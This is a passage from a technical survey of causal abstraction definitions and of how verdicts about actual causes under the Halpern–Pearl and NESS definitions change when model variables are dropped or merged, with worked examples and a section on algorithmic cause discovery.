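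Xia and Bareinboim's Proposition 1 relates their definition to constructive abstraction. A high-level model is layer-3 τ-consistent with a low-level model if and only if each can be replaced by a model with exactly the same counterfactual probabilities, such that the high-level replacement is a constructive abstraction of the low-level one.

The substitutes are necessary because constructive abstraction also covers contexts with probability 0. Suppose the drug model included a third genotype that nobody has, whose carriers would live on 5 mg and die on 10 mg. Both doses count as X = 1, so no high-level context could match such a patient. No constructive abstraction with these variables would then exist, even though the joint probabilities would be the same as before. The high-level model may also include a kind of patient with probability 0 and no low-level counterpart, so that the context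 map does not reach every high-level context.

In the proof, Xia and Bareinboim delete the low-level contexts that have no match and replace all the high-level background variables with a single one, whose values are response patterns. A response pattern lists the value that each high-level variable would take for every setting of the variables that directly affect it. In the drug example, X can take two values and survival can respond to X in four ways, so there are eight patterns. They prove that the distribution over response patterns determines every counterfactual probability. The context map sends each low-level context to its response pattern. For the converse, they start from the context map and argue that the joint probabilities are equal.

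The construction also helps with judgments about a particular patient. We can tell from joint probabilities how common each kind of patient is, but not which high-level context describes this one. Anyone who knows her low-level context can work out her response pattern and pick the high-level context with the same pattern.

Xia and Bareinboim consider the two definitions equivalent for practical purposes. This seems right for cases that actually occur, since the low-level contexts without a match have a total probability of 0. But the proposition depends on their list of permitted interventions. If interventions on dropped variables were permitted, Y = X XOR U would be layer-3 τ-consistent with the drug model, yet no substitutes could make it a constructive abstraction. A low-level substitute must have the same counterfactual probabilities as the original, so the genotype would still affect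 survival.

### Translating potential outcomes

Ibeling and Icard (2023), in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, define abstraction in a way that does not require equations. They start from the Rubin causal model, which gives each individual a list of potential outcomes. A potential outcome is the value a variable would take for that individual under a given intervention. The list may leave out some interventions. For each context, a structural causal model generates such a list covering every intervention.

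To translate a low-level list, one applies τ to each intervention and outcome. In the drug example, "dies on 5 mg, lives on 0 mg" becomes "dies with the drug, lives without it". If two low-level interventions have the same translation but their outcomes do not, the list has no translation. The high-level model abstracts the low-level one if the translated lists have the same distribution as the high-level lists. Each list contains one individual's outcomes under several interventions, so this definition directly preserves counterfactuals. The definition also determines the high-level distribution.

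Ibeling and Icard give the example of merging aspirin doses of 300, 400, 500 and 600 mg into "took aspirin". The merger works as long as all four doses would produce the same outcome in any given person. Statisticians make this assumption when they treat a drug as a single treatment. It is one part of the Stable Unit Treatment Value Assumption. The other part is that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome.

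An incomplete list can lead to incoherent counterfactuals. One of Ibeling and Icard's examples can be read as a case of one patient whose dose of a drug is 0, 1 or 2. She takes dose 1 and lives, but according to her list, she would die on dose 2. The high-level model merges doses 1 and 2 into "takes the drug". It then implies that she takes the drug and lives, but that she would die if someone made her take it. This violates composition, the principle that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. No structural causal model can represent these high-level outcomes, although one can represent the low-level ones.

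The low-level list includes an outcome for setting the dose to 2 but none for setting it to 1. If we add that she would live under do(X = 1), the translation would imply that she both lives and dies if someone makes her take the drug, so no abstraction with that potential outcome exists. Ibeling and Icard prove that every Rubin model, including those that violate composition, is a constructive abstraction of one that a structural causal model can represent. An apparent violation of composition may therefore come from merging variants of a treatment that have different effects.

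Dropped variables need the same care as in Beckers and Halpern's definitions. Setting a dropped variable translates to the empty intervention, so if the variable affects the others, its potential outcomes conflict with what actually happens. A Rubin model can leave these potential outcomes off its lists.

### What each definition secures

Englberger and Dhami use category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. They represent a causal model by its mechanisms and an abstraction by maps, one for each high-level variable. Running a low-level mechanism and then applying the map must give the same result as applying the map and then running the high-level mechanism.

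Englberger and Dhami prove that, for causal Bayesian networks, this amounts to agreement about the results of interventions. A causal Bayesian network gives the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes, but has no equations that fix the outcome in each context. Y = U and Y = X XOR U give the same network, in which half the patients survive with or without the drug, so no condition on such networks can distinguish the two equations. Englberger and Dhami also discuss how to recover constructive abstraction in their framework, which suggests that the limitation comes from the networks, not from category theory.

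Their rule for dropping variables also differs. A modeller may delete a variable from the graph only if it directly affects at most one other. By contrast, Xia and Bareinboim can drop a common cause because it becomes part of the background. They use cluster diagrams, which Anand, Ribeiro and colleagues defined in *Causal Effect Identification in Cluster DAGs* (2023). These diagrams show only which clusters affect which others, so two models can share a diagram and still disagree at every layer.

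The table's entries for uniform transformation and the three kinds of abstraction that build on it assume that the high-level distribution comes from the context map.

| Definition | Year | What it requires | Highest layer secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | 2017 | Same distribution over high-level states under each permitted intervention | Interventions |
| Uniform transformation | 2018 | An exact transformation for every distribution over low-level contexts | Counterfactuals about permitted interventions |
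| τ-abstraction | 2018 | A context map that reaches every high-level context, with τ determining the matches | Counterfactuals about permitted interventions; what actually happened only if the list includes the empty intervention |
| Strong τ-abstraction | 2018 | A τ-abstraction that permits every low-level intervention with a match and covers every high-level intervention | Counterfactuals about all high-level interventions |
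| Constructive abstraction | 2018 | A strong abstraction with one cluster for each high-level variable; read literally, dropped variables must have no effect on the rest | Counterfactuals about all high-level interventions |
| Rischel's condition | 2020 | Same outcome probabilities under interventions on the selected causes | Interventions |
| Counterfactual translation | 2023 | Same distribution over translated lists of potential outcomes | Counterfactuals about the outcomes on the lists |
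| Cluster diagram | 2023 | Same arrows between clusters | None by itself |
| Layer-3 τ-consistency | 2024 | Same joint probabilities under interventions on whole clusters | Counterfactuals about all high-level interventions |
| Categorical abstraction | 2025 | Maps that commute with the mechanisms | Interventions, for causal Bayesian networks |
| *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* | 2026 | No agreement about counterfactuals | Interventions at most |
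| *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* | 2026 | Agreement in every context | Counterfactuals about the interventions compared |

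## How verdicts about actual causes change between levels

Two models can agree about every counterfactual that the high-level one can express and still disagree about what caused what. This can happen because the leading definitions of actual causation test whether an event was a cause while holding other variables at their actual values, and the high-level model may lack those variables.

### Why "but for" is not enough

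Under the usual legal test, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, illustrates the test's limits with a forest fire. An arsonist drops a lit match and lightning strikes a tree. If both are needed to burn the forest down, each passes the test. If either is enough, the fire is overdetermined, and the test finds no cause because the forest would have burned down without the match or without the lightning.

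Preemption is a harder case, in which one process causes the outcome and cuts off another that would have caused it. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the counterfactual test even though her rock broke the bottle.

The usual model has five variables, each 0 or 1. ST and BT record whether Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH whether their rocks hit the intact bottle, and BS whether the bottle shatters. The equations are:

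- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

When both throw, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1.

### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual causation in 2001 and updated it in 2005. Halpern's modified version of 2015 is the simplest of the three. The candidate cause X = x can be one event or several together, and the outcome φ can be any combination of variable values joined by "and", "or" and "not". In a given model and context, X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

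- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually happen.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of other variables, and an alternative setting x′ of X, such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ while every variable in W kept its actual value.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X = x meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant events from causes. Halpern points out that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing also causes the fire. When a cause consists of several events, Halpern calls each of them part of a cause.

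AC2 is the main condition. If W is empty, it is the but-for test. Otherwise, it is the same test with the variables in W held at their actual values. These variables are called the witness here, although Halpern's formal witness also includes their values and x′. An event satisfies AC2 if at least one witness succeeds, so showing that it fails requires ruling out every possible W.

To test whether Suzy's throw is a cause, we can freeze any selection of BT, SH and BH, which gives eight sets. Freezing BH, either alone or with BT, shows that her throw is a cause, because if she had not thrown and Billy's rock had still not hit, the bottle would have survived. All eight sets fail for Billy's throw, because Suzy's rock hits whatever he does, so his throw is not a cause. The number of sets doubles with each extra variable, and Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete,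 which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check.

The original and updated definitions also let us set the variables in W to values they did not have. We can show that Suzy's throw was a cause by supposing that Billy did not throw. Without a further condition, supposing that Suzy did not throw would make Billy's throw a cause too. Both definitions therefore require that the outcome still happen when X has its actual value and W has the changed values, even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy had, and BH had kept its actual value of 0, the bottle would not have broken, so this attempt to make Billy's throw a cause fails, as do all the others.

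The 2005 update strengthened the safeguard by requiring that the outcome also still occur when we make only some of the changes to W. Hopkins and Pearl had described a prisoner who dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and shoots his. Under the original definition, A's loading the gun is a cause of death, because we may suppose that B shot and C did not. Under the updated definition it is not a cause, because if C had not shot and B had still not shot, the prisoner would have lived.

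When a match and lightning both occur and either alone would start the fire, each counts as a cause under the two older definitions. Under the modified definition, only the pair is a cause, and each event is part of it. Halpern proves that every part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the other two. He does not claim to have shown that his definition is the right one, and says he knows of no convincing way to show that for any definition. His 2016 book *Actual Causality* covers the versions in detail.

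### Dropping the variables for the hits

Suppose the high-level model keeps only the two throws and the bottle, with the equation BS = ST or BT. In every context, the two models agree on what would happen to the bottle under all four combinations of throws. The context map only has to record who throws, and the models are counterfactually consistent for any distribution over contexts.

The verdict still changes. When we test Suzy's throw, BT is now the only variable we can hold fixed. Its actual value is 1, so the bottle shatters even if Suzy doesn't throw, and her throw is not a cause by itself. Neither is Billy's, for the same reason. If neither had thrown, the bottle would not have shattered, so the two throws together are a cause. Suzy's throw, previously a cause by itself, is now only part of one, and so is Billy's, which previously was not part of any cause.

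In the low-level model, the pair of throws also meets AC2, but AC3 excludes it because Suzy's throw meets AC2 on its own. Her throw does so only when BH is held fixed at its actual value. In a model without BH, her throw no longer meets AC2 on its own, so AC3 doesn't exclude the pair and Billy's throw counts as part of the cause.

We can also move Billy's throw into the background, so that the equation becomes BS = ST or U, where U = 1 in this context. The counterfactuals about Suzy are still correct, but her throw is no longer even part of a cause. The original and updated definitions give the same answer, since they allow changes only to variables whose values are determined by the model's equations.

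A better definition applied to the high-level model could not fix this. Suppose that Billy's rock had arrived first, so that BH = BT and SH = ST and not BH. Billy's throw would then be a cause and Suzy's would not. Dropping the hit variables again gives BS = ST or BT, with both children throwing. The two low-level models give opposite verdicts but share the same high-level model and context, so any rule that uses only the high-level model and context must be wrong about at least one of them. Halpern notes that a single model can cover both orders of arrival if the context determines who hits first. That low-level model then has two contexts with opposite causes that are indistinguishable at the high level.

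Halpern's variations on the forest fire example show the same thing by adding variables rather than removing them. Suppose again that either the match or the lightning would be enough to start the fire.

- With variables only for match, lightning and fire, the two together are a cause under the modified definition.
- With an extra variable for "match but no lightning", which starts a fire as lightning does, the lightning alone is a cause, and the match is not even part of one.
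- With separate variables for "lightning only", "match only" and "both", the match and the lightning are each a cause.

In all three models, the same combinations of match and lightning burn the forest. Halpern considers the changes in verdict desirable, because the extra variables show which differences in how the fire came about matter to the modeller. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it means that a modeller who drops variables for convenience may change the verdict unintentionally.

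General causal effects are better behaved. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) defines "no causal effect" by checking every set of variables on which one can intervene. Removing variables leaves fewer sets to check, so a causal effect may disappear, but none can appear that was not there before. Billy's throw does not follow this pattern, since it becomes part of a cause only after the hits are gone. (A single event that is a cause by itself under the modified definition does follow it, because its witness is still available when we put the dropped variables back.)

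### Merging the hits instead

Merging the two hits into one variable changes the verdict, just as dropping variables does. Read literally, Beckers and Halpern's definition of constructive abstraction permits this merging, although it forbids dropping variables that affect the ones that remain.

Let H have four values: neither rock hits, only Suzy's does, only Billy's does, or both do. H contains the same information as SH and BH together. Setting both SH and BH corresponds to setting H, but setting only one of them has no high-level counterpart. The model with ST, BT, H and BS is therefore a constructive abstraction of the original that drops no variables.

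In the actual case, H is "only Suzy's". If we freeze H, the bottle shatters whether or not Suzy throws. If we do not freeze H and Suzy does not throw, Billy's rock hits and the bottle still shatters. The low-level witness required freezing Billy's hit while letting Suzy's change, which is impossible now that one variable represents both. The pair of throws is again a cause, and Suzy's throw is only part of it. This happens even though the model represents the fact that only Suzy's rock hit the bottle, and that fact is itself a cause of the shattering.

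Counterfactual consistency guarantees that the two levels agree about interventions on whole clusters, but a witness can consist of only part of a cluster, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

### A switch on a railway line

A train is approaching a junction where the line divides into two tracks that rejoin further on. An engineer flips a switch, so the train takes the right-hand track instead of the left, and arrives as it would have done anyway. The philosopher Ned Hall introduced the example in 2000. Let X = 1 if she flips the switch, A = 1 if the train takes the right-hand track, B = 1 if it takes the left-hand track, and Y = 1 if it arrives:

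- A = X
- B = not X
- Y = A or B

When X = 1, we can hold B at 0 and suppose she had not flipped the switch. The train then takes neither track and does not arrive, so flipping the switch is a cause of the arrival under all three Halpern–Pearl definitions. If we drop A and B, the equation becomes Y = 1 whatever X is, so no witness can exist and flipping the switch is not a cause.

The switch also stops being a cause if we merge A and B into one variable for the train's track, with four values like H. If we drop only one of the two variables, the verdict depends on which one. Without A, the equation is Y = X or B, and we can still freeze B, so the switch remains a cause. Without B, the equation is Y = A or not X, so the train arrives whenever X = 0, whatever we freeze, and the switch is no longer a cause.

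Many people would say that the low-level verdict was wrong, since flipping the switch affected the train's route but not whether it arrived. Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, counts this among the widely shared judgments that a theory should respect. Halpern reaches the same conclusion by adding normality to his account, in an extension he developed with Christopher Hitchcock. The extension rules out a witness if the situation it describes is less normal than the actual one. It is abnormal for a train to stay off the left-hand track when the switch points left, so the witness does not count. On this view, dropping the tracks corrects the low-level verdict.

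That reply cannot cover every case with these equations. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, discusses Hitchcock's story of a trainee assassin who shoots a victim while his supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee does not. Let X = 1 if the trainee shoots, A = 1 if his bullet hits, B = 1 if the supervisor shoots, and Y = 1 if the victim dies. The equations and context are the same as for the switch. Hardly anyone doubts that the trainee's shot caused the death. But in the model without A and B, the victim dies whatever the trainee does, so his shot is not a cause of the death.

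So we cannot conclude from the equations alone that the shot is a cause and the switch is not. Normality might separate the two cases. The witness for the shot being a cause is a situation in which the trainee does not shoot and the supervisor, contrary to her plan, does not shoot either. An account based on normality has to explain why this is less abnormal than a train that ignores the switch.

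For the modified definition, whether dropping the track variables changes the verdict also depends on which low-level model we start from. Instead of recording which track the train takes, we could record whether each track is blocked. Neither track is blocked, so under the modified definition we can only freeze both as clear, and the switch is not a cause. Under the two older definitions, the switch is a cause because we may suppose that the left-hand track was blocked.

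### A rival definition based on sufficient conditions

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS) of actual conditions for the outcome. In Beckers's formal version, an event directly causes a variable's value if the event and some other actual values together guarantee that value, whatever values the remaining variables take, and those other values do not guarantee it by themselves. An event also counts as a cause if a chain of direct causes connects it to the outcome.

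Beckers then adds a counterfactual condition, which requires that some alternative to the event would not have produced the same outcome through either the same chain of variables or only some of the variables in it. He calls the result the Counterfactual NESS definition.

In the detailed model, Suzy's throw shatters the bottle through SH (her rock hits it). If she had not thrown, the bottle would still have shattered, but through a chain that includes BH (Billy's rock hits it). Her throw is therefore a cause, while Billy's is not, because it starts no chain that leads to the shattering.

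If we drop the hits, each throw guarantees the shattering directly, and both are causes. If we merge the hits into H, neither throw is a cause. Suzy's throw leads to the shattering through H, but so would her not throwing. Billy's throw contributes nothing, because Suzy's is enough to determine H. The switch is a cause in the detailed model, where the two routes run through different variables, but not after we merge or drop the tracks.

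| Definition | Bottle, hits separate | Bottle, hits merged | Bottle, hits dropped | Switch, tracks separate | Switch, tracks merged or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and updated Halpern–Pearl | Suzy's throw | Each throw | Each throw | A cause | Not a cause |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | Suzy's throw | Both throws together | Both throws together | A cause | Not a cause |
| Counterfactual NESS | Suzy's throw | Neither throw | Each throw | A cause | Not a cause |

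An earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens is stricter. It counts an event as a cause only if some alternative to it would not have been a NESS cause of the same outcome through any chain. Under this definition, the switch is not a cause in any of these models, but the verdict on the bottle throws depends on the model. In the detailed bottle model neither throw is a cause, which Beckers regards as a mistake, while both are causes if the hits are left out.

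### Rejecting the coarser model

Gallow instead responds by denying that the coarse bottle model is correct. He discusses a network of neurons with nearly the same structure as the bottle example. In terms of rocks and bottles, the only difference is that BH depends directly on whether Suzy throws.

His rule for dropping an explained variable has three conditions. The variable must have one direct cause and at most one direct effect, its cause must not directly affect that effect, and every remaining equation must still be able to produce each value of its variable. In his version of the example, we may drop SH but not BH, because BH depends on both throws. In the switch example, we may drop A or B but not both, because the remaining equation would be Y = 1, which doesn't allow the train to fail to arrive.

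By this standard, a model can be incorrect even if all its counterfactuals are right. Gallow objects that BS = ST or BT represents the two throws as affecting the outcome along separate paths, although one can block the other. He also argues that the model must be incorrect because it treats the two throws alike when only one was a cause. That part of the argument assumes the low-level verdict, so it cannot support that verdict.

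Even with this rule, the Halpern–Pearl definitions are unstable, because the rule permits dropping B alone from the switch model, which reverses their verdict. Gallow's *A model-invariant theory of causation* (2021) presents a theory whose verdicts stay the same under all permitted removals and which also uses information about which values are normal. Gallow's *How to Trace a Causal Process* offers a theory with a one-way guarantee that adding variables never overturns a claim that something was a cause.

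### Low-level causes of high-level events

Beckers and Halpern end their paper on abstraction by raising another possibility, that a cause could belong to the low-level model and its effect to the high-level one. They think this idea could be useful but do not define the relation. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) followed up another of their closing suggestions, which concerned abstractions that hold only approximately. The idea of causation between levels seems to have had no comparable follow-up.

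In the Halpern–Pearl definitions, the outcome φ can be any combination of low-level values, so one way to start is to translate a high-level event into the statement that one of its realisations occurs, and then look for its causes in the low-level model. For the bottle, this gives the original verdict that Suzy's throw alone is a cause of the high-level event "the bottle shatters", because BH is still available as a witness. But we need the low-level model to find the cause this way.

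In the election with 53 yes votes out of 99, suppose that voter 3 was one of the 20 members of the first bloc who voted yes. If she had voted no, the bloc's total would have been 19, so her vote is a but-for cause of the high-level event G₁ = 20. In the high-level model, G₁ = 20 is a but-for cause of the proposition's passing, because a total of 16 would have left only 49 yes votes. But under the modified definition, her vote did not cause the proposition to pass. Reversing the result takes four changed votes, so any four yes votes together are a cause and hers is only part of one.

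The two claims cannot be linked into a causal chain because they compare the total of 20 with different alternatives. Her vote explains why the total was 20 rather than 19, while the result depends on its being 20 rather than 16 or less. Gallow makes the same point with a man who hails a taxi with his left hand because a dog has bitten his right. The bite explains why he used his left hand rather than his right. The taxi stopped because he used a hand at all, so the bite did not cause it to stop. A definition of causation across levels that allowed such chains would have to keep track of these alternatives.

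The opposite direction, from a high-level cause to a low-level effect, needs a bigger change. The Halpern–Pearl definitions require a cause to be a particular value of one or more variables. At the low level, G₁ = 20 means only that one of more than 573 million voting patterns occurred, and the definitions do not accept an "or" of that kind as a cause.

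## Conditions under which actual causes carry over

If a modeller drops or merges the variables for the hits, Suzy's throw is no longer a cause on its own, even though every counterfactual about the throws and the bottle stays correct. Judgments about actual causes carry over if further conditions hold. For single events under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, there is a short proof that one such condition is sufficient.

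### Witnesses made of whole clusters

The following result is a new derivation from Halpern's definition, not a published theorem. Suppose that the two models agree in every context under interventions on whole clusters, as they do in a constructive abstraction, which *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes as perhaps the paradigmatic kind. Take a context, a high-level event G = g that happens in it, and an outcome φ that also happens and that the high-level variables can express. At the low level, φ means that one of its realisations occurs. Let C be the cluster for G. Then:

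**G = g is an actual cause of φ in the high-level model exactly when some part of C passes the low-level dependence test (AC2) with a witness made of whole clusters other than C.**

The part may be all of C, and the witness may be empty. A single event automatically satisfies minimality (AC3), because the only smaller candidate is no event at all, and freezing variables at their actual values alone never changes the outcome.

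Suppose G = g is a high-level cause of φ. Then there is a set W of high-level variables and an alternative value g′ such that φ fails if we set G to g′ and hold W at its actual values. Let c′ be any realisation of g′. In the low-level model, we can set C to c′ and hold every variable in the clusters for W at its actual value. This intervention acts on whole clusters and corresponds to the high-level one. φ has the same truth value under both, so it fails in the low-level model too. All of C therefore passes the test with a whole-cluster witness.

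To go from low to high, suppose a part P of C passes the test. Then φ fails when we set P to some other values, hold certain whole clusters at their actual values and let the rest of C respond. Let c′ be the resulting values of all the variables in C. Setting the whole of C to c′ changes nothing further, because its variables already have those values, so φ also fails under an intervention on whole clusters. By agreement, φ fails under the high-level match, which sets G to τ(c′) and holds the other high-level variables at their actual values. If τ(c′) were g, the match would set every variable to its actual value and φ would still happen. So τ(c′) differs from g, and G = g passes the test.

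In the election, for example, any four of the first bloc's yes voters can serve as the part of the cluster that corresponds to the bloc's total, and the witness is empty.

Merging and dropping variables can therefore hide a single cause but never create one. If G = g is a high-level cause, its cluster passes the low-level test, and any smallest part of the cluster that passes is a low-level cause. But-for causes never disappear, because they need only the empty witness, which is always preserved. A modeller who expects no preemption can merge and drop variables freely as long as the two models give matching results for interventions on whole clusters.

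Suzy's throw fails the condition in both coarse bottle models because every successful witness includes BH. Dropping the hits removes BH, and merging them makes it only half of a cluster. To restore the verdict, we can drop SH and keep BH as a variable of its own:

- BH = BT and not ST
- BS = ST or BH

Holding BH at 0 again shows that Suzy's throw is a cause, and Billy's throw is again not part of any cause. The repair adds one variable, and adds no more when there are more backup throwers. With 99 backup throwers, each of whose rocks hits only if no earlier rock did, the low-level model has 201 variables. The high-level model needs only four: Suzy's throw, whether any backup throws, whether any backup's rock hits, and whether the bottle shatters.

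However, the witness the modeller must keep depends on the context. If Billy's rock sometimes arrives first, the modeller needs SH to show that his throw was the cause in those cases. The model must then keep both hits as separate variables, so all five of the original variables remain.

The result does not extend to causes that consist of several events. If several high-level events together are a cause, their clusters contain a low-level cause, but it may lie entirely within one cluster, as happens with the two throws in the coarse bottle model.

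The result also does not extend to the original and updated Halpern–Pearl definitions. Under those, Billy's throw is a cause by itself once the variables for the hits are removed, so simplification does create a single cause. Both definitions include a safeguard that is tested by returning variables to their actual values. A low-level model has more of these variables, so the safeguard is harder to pass there, and an event can pass it in the high-level model but fail it in the low-level one.

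One could also write the restriction on witnesses into the definition of a cause. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) generalises the modified definition by letting the witness come from a chosen set of formulas. If the set contains every conjunction of variable values, the definition gives the same causes as Halpern's. Restricting the set to formulas that fix whole clusters would give the low-level test used above. The verdicts at the two levels would then match by construction, but Suzy's throw would no longer count as a cause by itself at either level.

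### Causes in a log of actions

Banihashemi, Khan and Soutchanski (2022), in *From Actions to Programs as Abstract Actual Causes*, prove that judgments about causes carry over under a different definition of cause. This definition identifies causes from a log of actions, without reference to what would have happened otherwise. The primary cause of an effect is the action that made it true and after which it stayed true until the end of the log. An earlier action is also a cause if it made the primary cause possible or created the conditions under which the primary cause had its effect. The same rule then applies to still earlier actions.

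In one example, a rescue robot updates its software, drives to an emergency and removes rubble. Removing the rubble is the primary cause of the site being clear. Driving there is also a cause, because the robot has to be at the site to remove the rubble, but updating the software is not a cause.

Banihashemi and Soutchanski's group works in the situation calculus, a logic in which a situation is a history of actions. Their definition uses the order of actions in this history to handle much of what the Halpern–Pearl definitions handle by holding Billy's hit fixed at its actual value. Banihashemi and colleagues say their definition inherits the correct treatment of preemption from an earlier one by Batusov and Soutchanski (2018), at least when the history is a simple sequence of actions.

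At the high level, the robot has a single action, "rescue", which stands for a small program with two options, removing rubble or evacuating people. The high-level fact "the robot has helped" means that it has done either one. Because a program can run in more than one way, the paper defines a *weak potential cause* as a program that brings about the effect in at least one execution, and a *strong potential cause* as one that does so in every execution. Buying a winning lottery ticket is a weak cause of winning if the purchase is treated as a program that could have ended with a different ticket. The rescue program is a weak cause of the rubble being cleared and a strong cause of the robot having helped.

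The theories at both levels may leave some facts open, such as the initial state, so each allows a range of possible histories. An abstraction is sound if every set of histories that the low-level theory allows has a counterpart that the high-level theory allows. It is complete if every set that the high-level theory allows has a counterpart that the low-level theory allows. Counterparts must agree about all high-level facts, both at the start and after each high-level action. High-level conclusions can safely be used at the low level if the abstraction is sound, and low-level conclusions about high-level facts can safely be used at the high level if it is complete.

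The paper has four main theorems about causes:

- Theorem 15: if the abstraction is sound and two assumptions hold, the program for a high-level primary cause is the unique primary cause at the low level.
- Theorem 16 extends this to earlier causes, one link of the chain at a time. It requires the low-level theory to describe the starting point completely, because the conditions that an earlier action had to create could otherwise differ from one possibility to another.
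- Theorems 18 and 19 are the counterparts for complete abstractions. They carry primary and earlier causes from the low level to the high level.

In a sound abstraction, every way of carrying out a sequence of high-level actions has the same high-level results. The causes in Theorems 15 and 16 are therefore strong as well as weak. The robot's "rescue" action is the primary high-level cause of its having helped, so the program for "rescue" is the primary low-level cause, whichever option the robot takes.

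### Effects that lapse and return

Theorem 15 assumes that everything the low-level system does is part of carrying out some high-level action. A gust of wind that shifts the rubble would violate this assumption unless the high-level theory included an action for it. The theorem also assumes that if a low-level fact that helps define a high-level one is true before and after a high-level action, it stays true throughout the action.

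Banihashemi and colleagues justify the ban on flickering with a counterexample. The high-level action α corresponds to a single low-level step a, and β corresponds to the steps b₁ and b₂. The effect becomes true after a, false after b₁ and true again after b₂. For instance, α could be switching on a torch and β changing its battery, with light in the room as the effect. In the high-level log, the room is lit from α onwards, so switching on the torch is the primary cause. At the low level, the room goes dark when someone takes out the old battery.

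The paper concludes that β's program becomes the only primary cause at the low level. Its formal definition gives a slightly different result, because it requires the effect to be false when the program starts, but the room is already lit when the battery change begins. Neither program is a primary cause if we treat each as a whole, though putting in the new battery is one if we list all three steps separately. Either way, the high-level judgment about α does not carry over.

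The assumption needs to be stronger than the paper states. Suppose a room has two lamps and counts as lit if either is on. Action α switches on the first lamp. Action β switches the first lamp off and then the second on. There is no other way to operate the lamps. Only the first lamp is on before β, and only the second is on after it. Since neither is on at both times, the assumption doesn't restrict either lamp during β, yet the room is briefly dark. At the high level, α is the primary cause of the room being lit, but its low-level program is not, because the room did not stay lit. Theorem 15 is therefore false in this case. Applying the ban on flickering to the effect as a whole, as well as to the facts that define it, would repair the theorem. The robot example avoids this problem because cleared rubble stays cleared and evacuated people stay evacuated.

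Theorem 18 does not include either assumption, and it doesn't need them under the literal definition, because an effect that lasts through every low-level moment after a program ends also lasts through those that appear in the high-level log.

In the flickering light example, the low-level test uses a moment in time that the high-level log lacks, much as the test for Suzy's throw used a variable that the high-level model lacked. Banihashemi and colleagues expect the theorems to save computation because a high-level theory has fewer actions and facts to consider, but they leave computational questions to later work.

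### Searching simplified models for causes

Engineers who want to know why a machine failed may have thousands of recorded runs and no high-level model. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, simplify the records as they search and add detail back when the search fails. They adapt the original Halpern–Pearl definition to runs, with three conditions:

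- In some run, the candidate cause occurs and the failure follows.
- In some other run, neither occurs.
- In every run that matches the actual one on the variables along the causal path but differs on the others, the failure follows if the candidate occurs.

The definition has the logical form "there exists, there exists, for all". Claims that a run exists and claims about all runs need opposite simplifications. Finding one run with a given property in a sample is enough to show that such a run exists, so the method begins with a subset of the runs (an under-approximation). A claim about all runs is true if it holds for a larger set that contains them. For the third condition, the method therefore merges similar states, which keeps every original run and may add runs that never took place (an over-approximation).

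If the sample contains no suitable pair of runs, the algorithm enlarges it. If the third condition fails, the algorithm removes merged states that correspond to nothing in the original and tries again. The method is sound, meaning that any cause it finds in the simplified models is a cause in the full set of runs. It is not complete, because the loop may never end even if a cause exists.

The published proof of soundness has a mistake in the step about all similar runs. To establish the third condition, the proof must rule out runs that fit the description but do not end in failure. It instead considers runs that do not fit the description and do end in failure. The conclusion still follows if merging preserves whether the candidate occurs, whether the failure occurs, and how each run compares with the actual one, because any counterexample among the original runs would then also appear among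 the merged ones.

Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour explicitly require part of this, namely that merging states preserves comparisons on the variables along the causal path. In practice, their program does not merge states that lead to different outcomes.

The method was tested on three simulated systems. In the first, a car in a valley has to reach a flag on a hill within 100 steps. In one run, the neural network that controls the car immediately accelerates right, towards the flag, and the car never reaches it. In another run from the same position and speed, the network first accelerates left to gather momentum, and the car reaches the flag. The method identifies the first decision to accelerate right as the cause of the failure.

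The second system is a lunar lander. In two runs, the lander drifts to the same point left of the landing pad. In one, the controller fires the left engine, which pushes the lander back to the right, and the lander lands. In the other, the controller fires the main engine and the lander misses the pad. The decision to fire the main engine is the cause of the miss.

The third is an F-16 autopilot. In one failed climb, it applies 64% throttle in the first step and then full throttle with the nose pitched up at nearly 45 degrees. It then overcorrects, and the angle between the wings and the airflow drops to −17 degrees, below the limit of −15. A run with no throttle in the first steps reaches the target altitude safely. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour consider the first throttle decision the cause.

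The simplification saves a lot of time on the lunar lander data. The method handled 80,000 runs in under 250 seconds. Without the simplification, a general-purpose logic solver exceeded the 20-minute limit at 20,000 runs, and a direct search of the data did so at 55,000. The size of the initial sample also affects speed. For 1,000 runs of the car, starting with 1% of them took 28 rounds of refinement and about one second, while starting with 10% took two rounds and a tenth of a second.

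The verdicts are weaker than those of the full Halpern–Pearl definition. The method leaves out minimality, so a cause may include irrelevant events. Also, "every similar run" refers only to recorded runs, which usually cover only some of the possibilities.

### Causes that raise a probability

*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) extends the approach to systems with noise. Its low-level model is a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. The paper uses the philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn's probabilistic version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. In the paper's version, a candidate is a cause if the probability of reaching the failure by way of it is greater than the probability of reaching the failure without it. This must hold for some actual starting state and every counterfactual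 starting state that agrees with it on a chosen set of other variables, so the definition now has the form "there exists, for all".

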